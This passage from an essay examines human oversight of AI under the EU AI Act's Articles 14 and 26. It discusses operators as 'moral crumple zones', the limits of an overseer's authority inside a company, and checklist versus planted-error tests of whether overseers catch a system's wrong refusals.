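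In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly warns that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

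The early headline that blamed human error for the robotaxi's illegal pass in Austin partly fits Elish's description, because the car's software also contributed to the outcome. But operators do not always take the blame. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case.

The law partly addresses both critics' concerns. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management, are applied, so a provider cannot lawfully use an overseer to excuse an inaccurate system. Articles 14 and 26 also place their duties on companies, not on the overseer. SCHUFA tried unsuccessfully to pass responsibility to its clients.

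These rules protect an overseer less well inside her own company. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the law requires someone who can override the system but doesn't specify who that person is or how to enforce the duty. Article 26 does require the person to have authority and support. But if a bank gives its approver one minute per file and judges her by how many she completes, her authority to spend ten minutes on Ana's file is of little use.

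### Checking whether oversight works

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead. To meet a requirement like this, companies and regulators need a way to test overseers.

In one of the two approaches that Langer and colleagues compare, an auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This costs little, but a bank could pass without its overseer ever catching a mistake. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often offer only an organisational chart, assuming it will prove that they have assigned oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes some checklist items, such as whether a company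 has documented its oversight, but also a more demanding check of whether operators can actually supervise the system and intervene when necessary.

An empirical test would have overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and intervened correctly. For example, a bank could plant 20 wrongly refused applications in a test set of 400. If the overseer catches 12, her catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. The bank would also have to count the correct refusals she reversed.

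*Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests what such a test should measure. It judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to reduce it: a person can take over when the AI fails, detect and override its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The bank's test measures the second. To measure the third, the bank would also have to test the overseer and the system separately. The framework adds a layer of compliance oversight, in which someone such as a compliance officer enforces the rules and can order the company to retrain the system.

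Langer and colleagues accept that such tests are expensive, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. Some mistakes are also hard to plant because people disagree about what counts as one. For example, a refusal can be fair by one accepted definition and unfair by another. They suggest combining the approaches, such as by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

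That order seems wrong for decisions as serious as credit or medical treatment, because the checklist will give the clearest results for companies with the best-prepared paperwork. It would be safer to test the overseer on planted errors first, then use the checklist to find out why she missed any. A test should also confirm that a person is doing the work. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

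Article 14 sets no pass mark for tests of human oversight. Unlike Britain's guidance on safety alarms, the Act contains no figure for deciding whether catching 60% of wrong refusals is enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but the European standards are still to come. Until they arrive, a regulator could at least give no credit for oversight that a company has not tested, and judge the system by the mistakes it makes without human oversight.
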